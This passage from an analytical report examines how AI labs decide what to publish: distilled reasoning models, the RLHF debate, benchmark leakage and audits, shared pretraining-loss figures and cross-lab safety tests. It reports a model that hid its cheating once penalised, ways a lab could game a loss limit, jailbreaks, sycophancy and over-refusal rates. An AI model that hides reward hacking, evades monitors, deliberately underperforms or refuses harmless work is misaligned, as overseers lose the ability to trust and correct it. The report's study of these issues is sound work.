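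R1's weights were more useful than any recipe to a group that only wanted a good small model. DeepSeek reached 72.6% by training a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's worked solutions, compared with 47% by training the same model with reinforcement learning. But people with the weights could also retrain R1 to remove its safeguards, as Guo and colleagues warned.

Publication also let others test why the method worked, which nobody outside OpenAI could have done for the method behind o1. In June 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models with random rewards, which contained no information about whether its answers were right. Its score on a mathematics test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Random rewards did little for models from other developers. Many of the early reproductions had used Qwen models, so their gains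 were weaker evidence for the method than they had seemed.

OpenAI's secrecy gave it a lead of about four months over DeepSeek, close to the usual lag between closed and open-weight models. Secrecy protected OpenAI less against everyone else, because DeepSeek then published what OpenAI had withheld. A lab deciding whether to keep a method secret should therefore consider which competitor is most likely to publish it, as well as which is closest to finding it.

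### The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

R1's training method was capability research, so DeepSeek had no safety reason to spread it. The choice is harder when a safety method also makes models more useful. The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgements. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI and defended that work in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

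Christiano argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder safety problems until somebody has built the basic solution. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, need the same ingredients. Building the basic version also shows how it fails, which researchers could otherwise only guess at.

He thought the harm was small. In his view, a company could do nearly as well by training a model to imitate good answers, and others would have developed RLHF before long. He also thought avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, so progress would have been more sudden once they noticed. His wild guess was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

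Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work, since the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set up its own RLHF training was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

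Habryka's and Christiano's estimates were closer than they first seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano agreed this was plausible, and guessed that forgoing ChatGPT's release would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra $10 billion would do perhaps three to five times as much damage as ordinary AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards general AI.

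They still disagreed about whether imitation would have produced an equally good product. Habryka pointed to the chatbot Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in early 2023, which behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. He believed, based on another commenter's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons between two OpenAI models, one with RLHF and one without, and thought the differences were modest. But OpenAI might have changed other things between those two models, so that comparison didn't reliably isolate the effect of RLHF either.

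DeepSeek's figures for R1 provide some later evidence. The last stage of R1's training combined rewards for correct reasoning with reward models, which score answers for helpfulness and harmlessness in place of a human judge.

| Test | Before the last stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (preferred answers) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |

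This training stage made R1's answers much more appealing but barely improved its mathematics. The stage combined several kinds of reward, so the results don't isolate the effect of preference training. They do fit Christiano's view that preference training adds little to a model's underlying ability, and Habryka's view that it removes an obstacle to selling the model.

DeepSeek's experience also supports Christiano's claim that people learn about a technique's failures by using it. When DeepSeek trained R1 against the helpfulness reward model for too long, R1's reward kept rising while its programming got worse. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, and published the finding.

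Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the early safety work achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit. He is right, but most of the argument was about the decision to develop RLHF and launch ChatGPT, and OpenAI could have launched ChatGPT without publishing how it worked. Publishing the papers did a smaller harm by helping OpenAI's competitors catch up, and neither side estimated how much.

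### Publishing interpretability research

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model's internal computations produce its answers. It has caused a similar argument, because engineers who understand a model may also see how to improve it. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a Transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of a pattern and predict that it will continue the same way. A Stanford team designing an alternative to the Transformer then tested existing alternatives for this ability. They did badly, and the team designed its new architecture, H3, to do better.

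The finding helped capability research, but it is hard to say how much. The Stanford team also used an older test of recall, which might have led it to the same design without the finding. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023) that no general rule would work. They recommended showing findings with a high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely.

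Later results give reason to doubt both the benefits and the risks. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside a model, were worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. The team moved most of its effort elsewhere. If a lab had kept this tool secret because it seemed too powerful, other groups would have taken longer to find out that it didn't yet work very well.

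### Comparing the gain in safety with the gain in speed

A lab can measure both the benefits and the harms of publishing a mixed method in months of safety work. Suppose the field has ten safety teams, and the method would save each team that adopts it three months of work. Suppose it would also make models cheaper to train, bringing dangerous systems two weeks closer. All ten teams would lose those two weeks, a total of about 4.6 months of work. Publishing would gain time overall if at least two teams adopted the method. If dangerous systems came four weeks closer, at least four teams would have to adopt it.

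The lab therefore has to estimate who would adopt the method, how much it would help them with safety, how much it would speed up everyone's progress, and whether the lab could publish the parts that help safety without the rest. It can ask other safety teams about adoption and the safety benefit. The effect on everyone's progress is the hardest to estimate, since Christiano and Habryka disagreed about it even after ChatGPT had appeared. Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to being dangerous, so weeks lost early may matter less.

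The fourth can make the other estimates unnecessary. In the earlier hypothetical, the monitor might be cheap because the lab chose better examples of sabotage. Competitors could do little else with those examples, so publishing them would hardly speed anyone up. If the monitor is instead cheap because of a general trick for training any model, the lab could publish the examples and the monitor's design but withhold the trick.

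RLHF is harder to separate because the same procedure teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to follow ordinary ones, but a lab can separate the data. DeepSeek trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that differed in helpfulness, and another on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. A lab could publish the second dataset and withhold the first, provided the unsafe answers passed a review for misuse.

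### Whether other labs adopt safety methods, and whether it helps

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that exchanging safety methods leads labs to adopt good ones quickly and raises the minimum standard across the industry. That is plausible, but he offers it as a reason for labs to cooperate and doesn't measure either effect. Evidence that labs adopt a published method is also much easier to find than evidence that the method makes their models safer.

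Labs do adopt safety methods when those methods also improve the product. RLHF, for example, spread from OpenAI to most of the industry, including DeepSeek. But adopting a safety method doesn't guarantee a safe model. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as only moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and warned that people could get around R1's safeguards to obtain plans for making explosives.

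Labs have less commercial reason to adopt tools that only look for problems, but some people do use them. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays the users and software that the model being tested deals with, and a third model scores the conversation for bad behaviour. Anthropic tried it on 14 models from several companies, and its early users included the UK's AI Security Institute. In the same year OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Both cases show that outsiders can use a lab's tests. To show that the tests reduce bad behaviour, a developer would have to report that it found a problem this way, fixed it, and then saw it less often in new tests.

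A joint paper can show that researchers at different labs agree on a practice before any lab has adopted it. In July 2025 more than 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that developers can catch some bad behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and that some kinds of training could make this impossible. In March, OpenAI had reported that when its researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The joint paper asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models and to consider this when deciding how to train them.

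Outsiders can check whether a developer follows such advice only if it describes its training in detail, as DeepSeek did in the *Nature* version. Its helpfulness reward covered only R1's final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. But its harmlessness reward covered the reasoning too, and that kind of pressure could teach a model to hide harmful thoughts. DeepSeek had trained R1 before the joint paper appeared, so this isn't evidence that it ignored the advice. But if a lab publishes only the claim that its model's reasoning can be monitored, outsiders can't check for the same problem.

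DeepSeek also gave a small example of how to measure a method's effects. To stop R1 from mixing languages, it had added a reward for the share of words in the right language. It then trained a small model with and without this reward. With the reward, the model kept to one language throughout training, while without it the reasoning gradually became more mixed. The model was about equally good at mathematics either way, but slightly worse at programming with the reward. A lab that publishes a safety method could include the same kind of comparison, so that other labs know what they would gain and lose by adopting it.

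## Releasing a shared benchmark and keeping it valid

Labs can compare the benefits and drawbacks of a safety method only if they measure them the same way. If one lab reports that its monitor catches 95% of planted sabotage and another reports 85%, the second monitor may still be better if the second lab hid its sabotage more cleverly. A shared benchmark removes that doubt by testing both monitors on the same cases with the same scoring rule.

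A benchmark also gives researchers a target, as the automatic score did in the TopCoder contest. Other groups can use it to test a claimed improvement with a few hours of computing instead of repeating months of work. But a shared target can lead every lab to settle on one approach too early, and it misleads them all if the score stops measuring what its designers intended. Before releasing a benchmark, a lab therefore needs a plan for keeping the scores meaningful once other people start training models to do well on it.

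### Which items to publish

Other groups can use public items to find mistakes in the questions and to see how a model goes wrong. Held-out items show whether a model can solve problems it hasn't seen. If the lab with the cheap monitor has 1,000 planted acts of sabotage and wants to publish half, it should choose that half at random. If it publishes the clearest cases as examples and keeps the subtle ones private, every monitor will do worse on the held-out half, and nobody will be able to tell whether a developer trained on the public half.

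The held-out half also has to be large enough. A score p on n items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), so for a score of 70%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points with 500 items but 6.5 points with 50. With only 50 items, the lab couldn't reliably tell a monitor that catches 70% of sabotage from one that catches 80%.

Some benchmark items may be in a model's training data before the benchmark exists. SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real faults in open-source programs, took both the faults and the repairs from GitHub, a public site, so any model trained on GitHub may have been trained on the answers. Scale AI tried to avoid this in 2025 with SWE-bench Pro, which has three sets of problems. The public set comes from programs whose licences discourage companies from training on them, the second set is kept private, and the third comes from start-ups whose code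 had never been public.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, uses several levels of secrecy. It divided ARC-AGI-2 as follows.

| Set | Puzzles | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Everyone |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Everyone |
| Semi-private evaluation | 120 | ARC Prize and the companies whose models it tests online |
| Private evaluation | 120 | ARC Prize only |

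ARC Prize tested the puzzles on people and used the results to make the three evaluation sets about equally hard. To test a commercial model, it must send the puzzles to the company's servers and rely on the company's promise not to keep them. The private set is the safest because contestants hand over their programs, which run offline. No frontier lab would hand over its best model this way, so the private set can't be used to test the strongest models.

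### Who runs the test and who sees the answers

A lab that tests its own model can choose favourable settings, which can affect the score as much as the model does. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize ran both tests and published the scores on the same day. Only the first score allows a fair comparison with other companies' models, though the second may be the right one for other purposes. Whoever releases a benchmark should also release the software that runs it and ask developers to report any changes they make.

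The best-known dispute about access to answers concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. In December OpenAI said that its model o3 had solved 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had promised orally not to train on them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's funding or access. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organisation should have insisted on the right to tell them.

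Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a lab can benefit from answers without training on them, for example by using them to choose between two versions of a model, and outsiders could not check an oral promise. Epoch AI later withheld from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, compared with 25% in OpenAI's December test. This gap is not strong evidence that OpenAI benefited from the answers, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had let its model compute for longer, and Epoch AI had used a different selection of problems.

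Even private test items become less reliable as they are reused, because every score reveals a little about them. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model, each able to solve half of all problems of a certain kind. On a held-out set of 100 such problems, the standard error is 5 points, so the luckiest version will score about 62%. A developer who reports that version's score gains 12 points without improving the model. Over four contests, ARC Prize and its predecessors gave contestants about 10,000 scores from the same 100 private puzzles. Organisers can slow this down by limiting how often each developer may submit and by keeping a second set for the final result only.

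### Detecting leakage

Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 public items and 70% on 500 held-out ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2/500 + 0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.027,

so the gap of 0.10 is 3.7 standard errors. If the two sets were equally hard for the model, a gap that large would appear by chance about once in 4,000 tests. With 50 items in each set, the same gap would be only 1.2 standard errors and would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

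Chance is therefore an unlikely cause with 500 items, but the held-out items might be harder. Testing a model trained before the benchmark came out is a good way to check. If that model scores 60% on the public items and 59% on the held-out ones, difficulty explains about one point of the ten-point gap, leaving nine. This correction adds uncertainty because one old model's scores are noisy too, so it is better to test several.

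FrontierMath shows how misleading small sets can be. In January 2026, Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. The model solved 5 of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 whose solutions it didn't. Leakage would have produced the opposite pattern. The held-out problems were probably easier for the model, and that difference could have hidden a modest amount of leakage.

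When a benchmark has no held-out set, researchers can write one. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote roughly 1,200 new problems matching the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular public test of school arithmetic. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on the old ones, while the frontier models of the time showed little sign of a gap. Models that assigned unusually high probability to the text of the old problems also tended to have larger gaps, as one would expect if they had seen that text in training.

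*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023), by Yonatan Oren and colleagues, presents a test for contamination based on the order of a benchmark's questions. If a model has never seen the benchmark, the published order should be no more probable to it than a random one. Without contamination, there is a 1% chance that the model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to each of 99 random ones. The test needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide, and it doesn't detect contamination if the developer shuffled or reworded the questions.

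None of these methods can prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated. A gap between public and held-out scores can disappear because the held-out items have also leaked. A developer can also train on thousands of new problems that closely imitate the public ones, which raises the public score without any of the answers appearing in the training data.

### Auditing the questions

A benchmark can mislead people even if no model has seen it, because its grading may be wrong. In 2024 OpenAI had programmers screen SWE-bench and select 500 sound problems, which became SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 of those problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a detail that the problem never mentioned.

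That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached about 81%, so the benchmark could measure very little further improvement. A model that scored well above 84% would have had to guess the unstated details or remember them. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Its audit looked only at problems that models failed, so it probably missed faults that let models pass, such as tests that accept wrong solutions.

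A replacement needs the same scrutiny, and OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro as well in 2026.

Epoch AI found even more errors in its own benchmark, FrontierMath. The second version, released in June 2026, corrected errors in 42% of all the problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Secrecy had probably made these errors harder to find, since few mathematicians could read the problems. But publishing a benchmark doesn't guarantee that its errors will be corrected quickly. Anyone could read SWE-bench Verified, yet nobody published a thorough audit of it for a year and a half.

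Auditors can save time by starting with the questions where several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the official one. They should also check a random sample of the rest. After a correction, the organiser needs to give the benchmark a new version number and retest the leading models, or readers will mistake the removal of bad questions for progress.

### Leaderboards and selective submission

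A leaderboard that ranks models by score encourages developers to submit only their best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues studied this on Chatbot Arena, where visitors see two anonymous models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Before Meta released Llama 4, it privately tested 27 versions on the site and could choose which scores became public.

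If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 20 points better than it was. New votes after the release would remove that luck. But a developer with 27 attempts can also find the style that voters like, and new votes wouldn't remove that advantage. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 adjusted for conversation, which reached second place. When the site tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd.

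Large companies also got more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all its data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. When they trained a model with Arena data, it won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test, compared with 23.5% without that data. LMArena, which runs the site, disputed some of the figures and replied that any developer could test as many versions as it liked, so companies that tested fewer hadn't been treated unfairly. That answers the complaint about unequal rules, but readers of the ranking still couldn't see how many versions a developer had tested to get each score. An organiser can solve this by publishing the number of private tests beside each score and not letting developers withdraw scores.

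### When to retire a benchmark

Benchmarks now saturate quickly. The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025, and Epoch AI declared it saturated in September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version. A lab that waits until a benchmark is nearly saturated to start designing the next one will probably be too late.

A benchmark also stops being useful when the share of faulty questions is as large as the differences between the leading models. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, nobody can learn much from comparing scores of 94% and 96%. Once the organiser retires the benchmark, the held-out items no longer need to be secret, so it can publish them unless they're dangerous. Outsiders can then check old scores and look for errors.

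### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers also use benchmarks to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. Publishing such a test could help attackers. It could also make the test useless, because developers want a low score on it, unlike on most benchmarks, and might train the model to fail the public questions without removing the knowledge behind them.

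*The WMDP Benchmark*, published by Nathaniel Li and colleagues in 2024, is a public test of hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers removed questions they considered too sensitive and asked about related knowledge instead, so anyone can run the test and check a developer's claim. Because of this substitution, the test measures danger only indirectly. A model that answers questions about related biology might still be unable to help in a laboratory.

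Jasper Götting and colleagues made the opposite choice for their *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), sharing its 322 questions with selected developers but not publishing them. The questions cover practical problems in virus laboratories. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%. Keeping the questions private probably makes the test a better guide to practical danger, but it also prevents most scientists from checking the official answers. Those checks matter because benchmarks can contain errors, as FrontierMath did.

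The same difficulty affects outside evaluators' reports on a lab's models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. To judge a risk, readers may need information that the lab regards as a trade secret. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but lets evaluators tell readers whether it made major redactions.

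Results from a closed test are weak evidence that a model is safe if nobody outside the lab has checked the test. A lab can keep its test closed and still publish the number of questions, who wrote them, how experts scored, what help the model had, and a few harmless examples. It can also pay a second team of specialists to answer the questions independently, then publish how often their answers differed from the official ones.

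### OpenAI publishes its log-perplexity

Besides questions and answers, a common test can use log-perplexity, the average error in predicting the next token, which developers can compute on any text. Hindustan Times notes that frontier labs usually treat their log-perplexity figures as trade secrets. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures from GPT-3.5 onwards and proposed that other labs do the same.

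The figures measure each model on a fixed, held-out sample of OpenAI's own code after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. If the logarithms are natural, as they usually are, a model with a log-perplexity of 0.99 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and a model with 0.76 gives it about 47%.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives more exact values for several models. It also reports their scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, which measures the finished model.

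| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | |

Pachocki thinks that models gain important new abilities as this number falls. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps. Below 0.8, models became far better at cybersecurity and mathematics, and at about 0.76 they began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. He expects more changes between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. But thezvi doubts that the lower number caused the progress in mathematics, since almost everything about the models was improving at the same time.

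Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought that the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Publication may have done OpenAI little harm, because competitors learn how good its pretrained models are but not how to build one. The company didn't publish its methods, its data or the size of its models. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whom thezvi quotes, argued that such numbers can't be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI was willing to publish them. Publishing them could still intensify a race, as in the model where teams that know one another's capabilities take more risks.

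OpenAI wanted to slow that race. Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements. No lab would go past a limit until researchers reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He also wants common rules for testing models near each limit. PYMNTS points out that he did not name a first limit or a date.

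The figures quickly proved useful to outsiders. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to earlier investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to AI systems doing the research.

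Some of the pattern could come from how it was measured. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact, and thezvi reports that the held-out sample is small. GPT-4o also splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and OpenAI may not have corrected for that. But this change came in 2024, so it can't explain why the curve became steeper in 2026.

### Comparing losses between labs

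Microsoft was the first company other than OpenAI to publish a figure. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said the company's MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, about the same as the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the test set, and its model uses the same tokenizer, so the two numbers are directly comparable. Suleyman called this a special case. Other labs have neither the test set nor the tokenizer.

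Different tokenizers make the raw numbers misleading. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well. One cuts it into tokens of four bytes on average and has a loss of 0.80 per token. The other uses tokens of 3.2 bytes, so each token contains less text and is easier to predict. Dividing the loss by the length of a token gives

0.80/4 = 0.20 and 0.64/3.2 = 0.20.

The second model therefore reports a loss of 0.64 although it is no better. On OpenAI's scale, it would appear to have fallen below the 0.68 at which Pachocki expects new abilities, while the first would still be far above it. Suleyman suggests that labs instead report bits per byte, which is the loss per byte divided by the natural logarithm of 2. Both models score 0.29 on this measure.

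Bits per byte corrects for differences between tokenizers, but not for how predictable the text is. Code that follows a strict style is easier to predict than poetry, and a company's models may predict the company's own code unusually well if they have trained on similar code. Nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft can look at the test set to judge how much this matters. Pachocki notes that testing on code would make older models such as GPT-2 look worse than they are, because of what they trained on.

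Another complication is that no model can remove all of the error. The loss fell by 19% from GPT-4o to the unreleased model, but if 0.50 of it is unavoidable, the part that better models can remove fell by 43%. Nobody knows the true minimum loss, so the same drop could represent very different amounts of progress, and a fixed limit could be much closer to that minimum than it looks.

### Anthropic's reply

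On 4 December, Anthropic responded to OpenAI's curve by publishing its own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Before then, thezvi had thought securities law might keep Anthropic silent until mid-December. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led OpenAI's work on scaling laws in 2020.

Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.279 for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, then to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, and 0.225 for an internal model from November. These numbers are much lower than OpenAI's only because Anthropic measures its loss on different data and in different units. Kaplan says that readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Both curves become steeper in 2026, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's acceleration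 was an accident of its test set, although each lab measured its own models.

Kaplan welcomed the exchange of figures but opposed using them alone as a limit, mainly because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the capability index. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's three versions of Sonnet with a loss of 0.279 score 130, 133 and 140, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

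Pachocki had listed this weakness himself, along with the differences between labs' data, the unknown floor, and the lack of a direct connection to any task that people care about. The weakness affects when progress appears to have accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its own index to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. On OpenAI's loss curve, the acceleration begins in February 2026, so a regulator who watched only the loss would have missed almost two years of faster progress.

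The loss can still show things that benchmarks miss. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when there is time to prepare for a stronger model, and it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It is a useful early warning when it falls, but a steady loss isn't evidence that capabilities have stopped rising. Training compute may be an even worse guide to capabilities. Anthropic disclosed at the same time that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a common legal threshold for frontier models.

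Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. He gives some evidence that larger pretrained models are easier to make safe. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the smallest of four recent models scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67. But four models is a very small sample, and the largest was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested, which may partly explain its better score. Kaplan concedes that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for wanting a limit on pretraining.

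### Making a shared loss hard to manipulate

A limit on how low a model's loss can go would reverse the usual incentive, because a lab near the limit would want its loss to look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to any token with a Z in it, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. A lab could manipulate the loss less obviously by having the model give one token in every thousand a probability of e^(−100) and predict the rest as before. The average loss would rise by about 0.1, enough to make a model at 0.70 look like one at 0.80.

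Kaplan adds that this kind of manipulation would barely hurt a lab's sales, because customers don't choose a model for its low pretraining loss. A lab that wanted a worse score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Labs could also raise their loss without meaning to cheat, for instance by training a model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and to retrain a copy of the model to see whether better predictions are easy to recover.

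They support the proposal anyway, as one part of a wider agreement. They worry more that labs would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If a lab then broke the agreement, or a thief stole the methods, progress could jump. They would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods.

The comparison between labs is easier to fix, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset. The third party could collect new text that no lab has trained on, in several languages and programming languages, and replace it regularly. Embedded evaluators could run the test inside each lab and publish the result in bits per byte. Kaplan wants such evaluators to verify measurements on unreleased models and labs to track three things besides loss: scores on a capability index, a model's ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is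 speeding up AI research. An evaluator who had all four measurements would notice a model like o3, whose abilities rose while its loss stayed almost the same.

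## Choosing recipients and timing within the law

A lab has options between keeping a finding secret and telling everyone. It can tell other labs, let outside evaluators check the finding and report on it, or publish after a delay. Each option keeps the finding from some people who could have used it. The law also forbids some exchanges between companies and requires some disclosures.

### Warnings between labs

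The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which large AI companies work together on safety. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to exchange information about serious dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds:

- flaws in models, such as poisoned training data or jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards
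- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and the people behind those attempts
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, attacking computers or acting autonomously

Under this list, members could tell one another that the monitor from the earlier hypothetical case failed on the third model, because that is a flaw. The list doesn't clearly cover the monitoring method itself, which is a safety technique, so a lab that wanted to give the method to competitors would probably need a separate agreement.

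The exchange agreement isn't public, and Felstead found very few details about how it works. Sharing is voluntary, so a member may be able to receive warnings without giving any. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test sets for dual-use prompts.

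This is some evidence that members use the agreement, but it comes from the organisation that runs it. The update doesn't include the number of warnings or an example of one company fixing a flaw because another had reported it. The Forum could publish the number of warnings and the typical time to a fix without revealing the flaws.

In June, the Forum's director listed its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). That leaves out xAI, the Chinese labs, small developers and universities. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. Sharing the details of a jailbreak only with members makes sense while nobody has fixed it, because every additional recipient could leak it. The restriction is harder to justify once members have protected their own models, because then only outsiders are still exposed.

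### Two labs test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more public kind of exchange in the summer of 2025. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models and relaxed some of its own external filters so the tests could run. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They showed each other the results before publishing them on 27 August, to reduce the chance of misunderstandings.

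*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. In its most laborious test, a version of Claude invented situations and played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude also scored the conversations, usually without being told which model had taken part. No model was badly misaligned, and o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks, and a direct request was often enough. Every model except o3 agreed with users too readily, and some conversations ended with a model encouraging a delusion.

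OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions, Claude declined to answer as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but gave more false answers.

The two halves suggest opposite conclusions about whose models refuse too much. In Anthropic's scenarios, o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 4 in less than 1%. Both results can be correct, because Anthropic tested refusals to do harmless work and OpenAI tested refusals to answer questions when the model couldn't search the web. A lab that used only its own tests could easily have missed the weakness that the other lab's tests revealed.

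Anthropic said the exercise taught it about its models' limitations and improved its tools. OpenAI said the results supported its existing research priorities and that Anthropic's stranger scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing, extended its own testing. It also wanted more standardized software for running such tests. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but it launched that model only about a month after the testing ended, so most of the work on those improvements was probably already under way.

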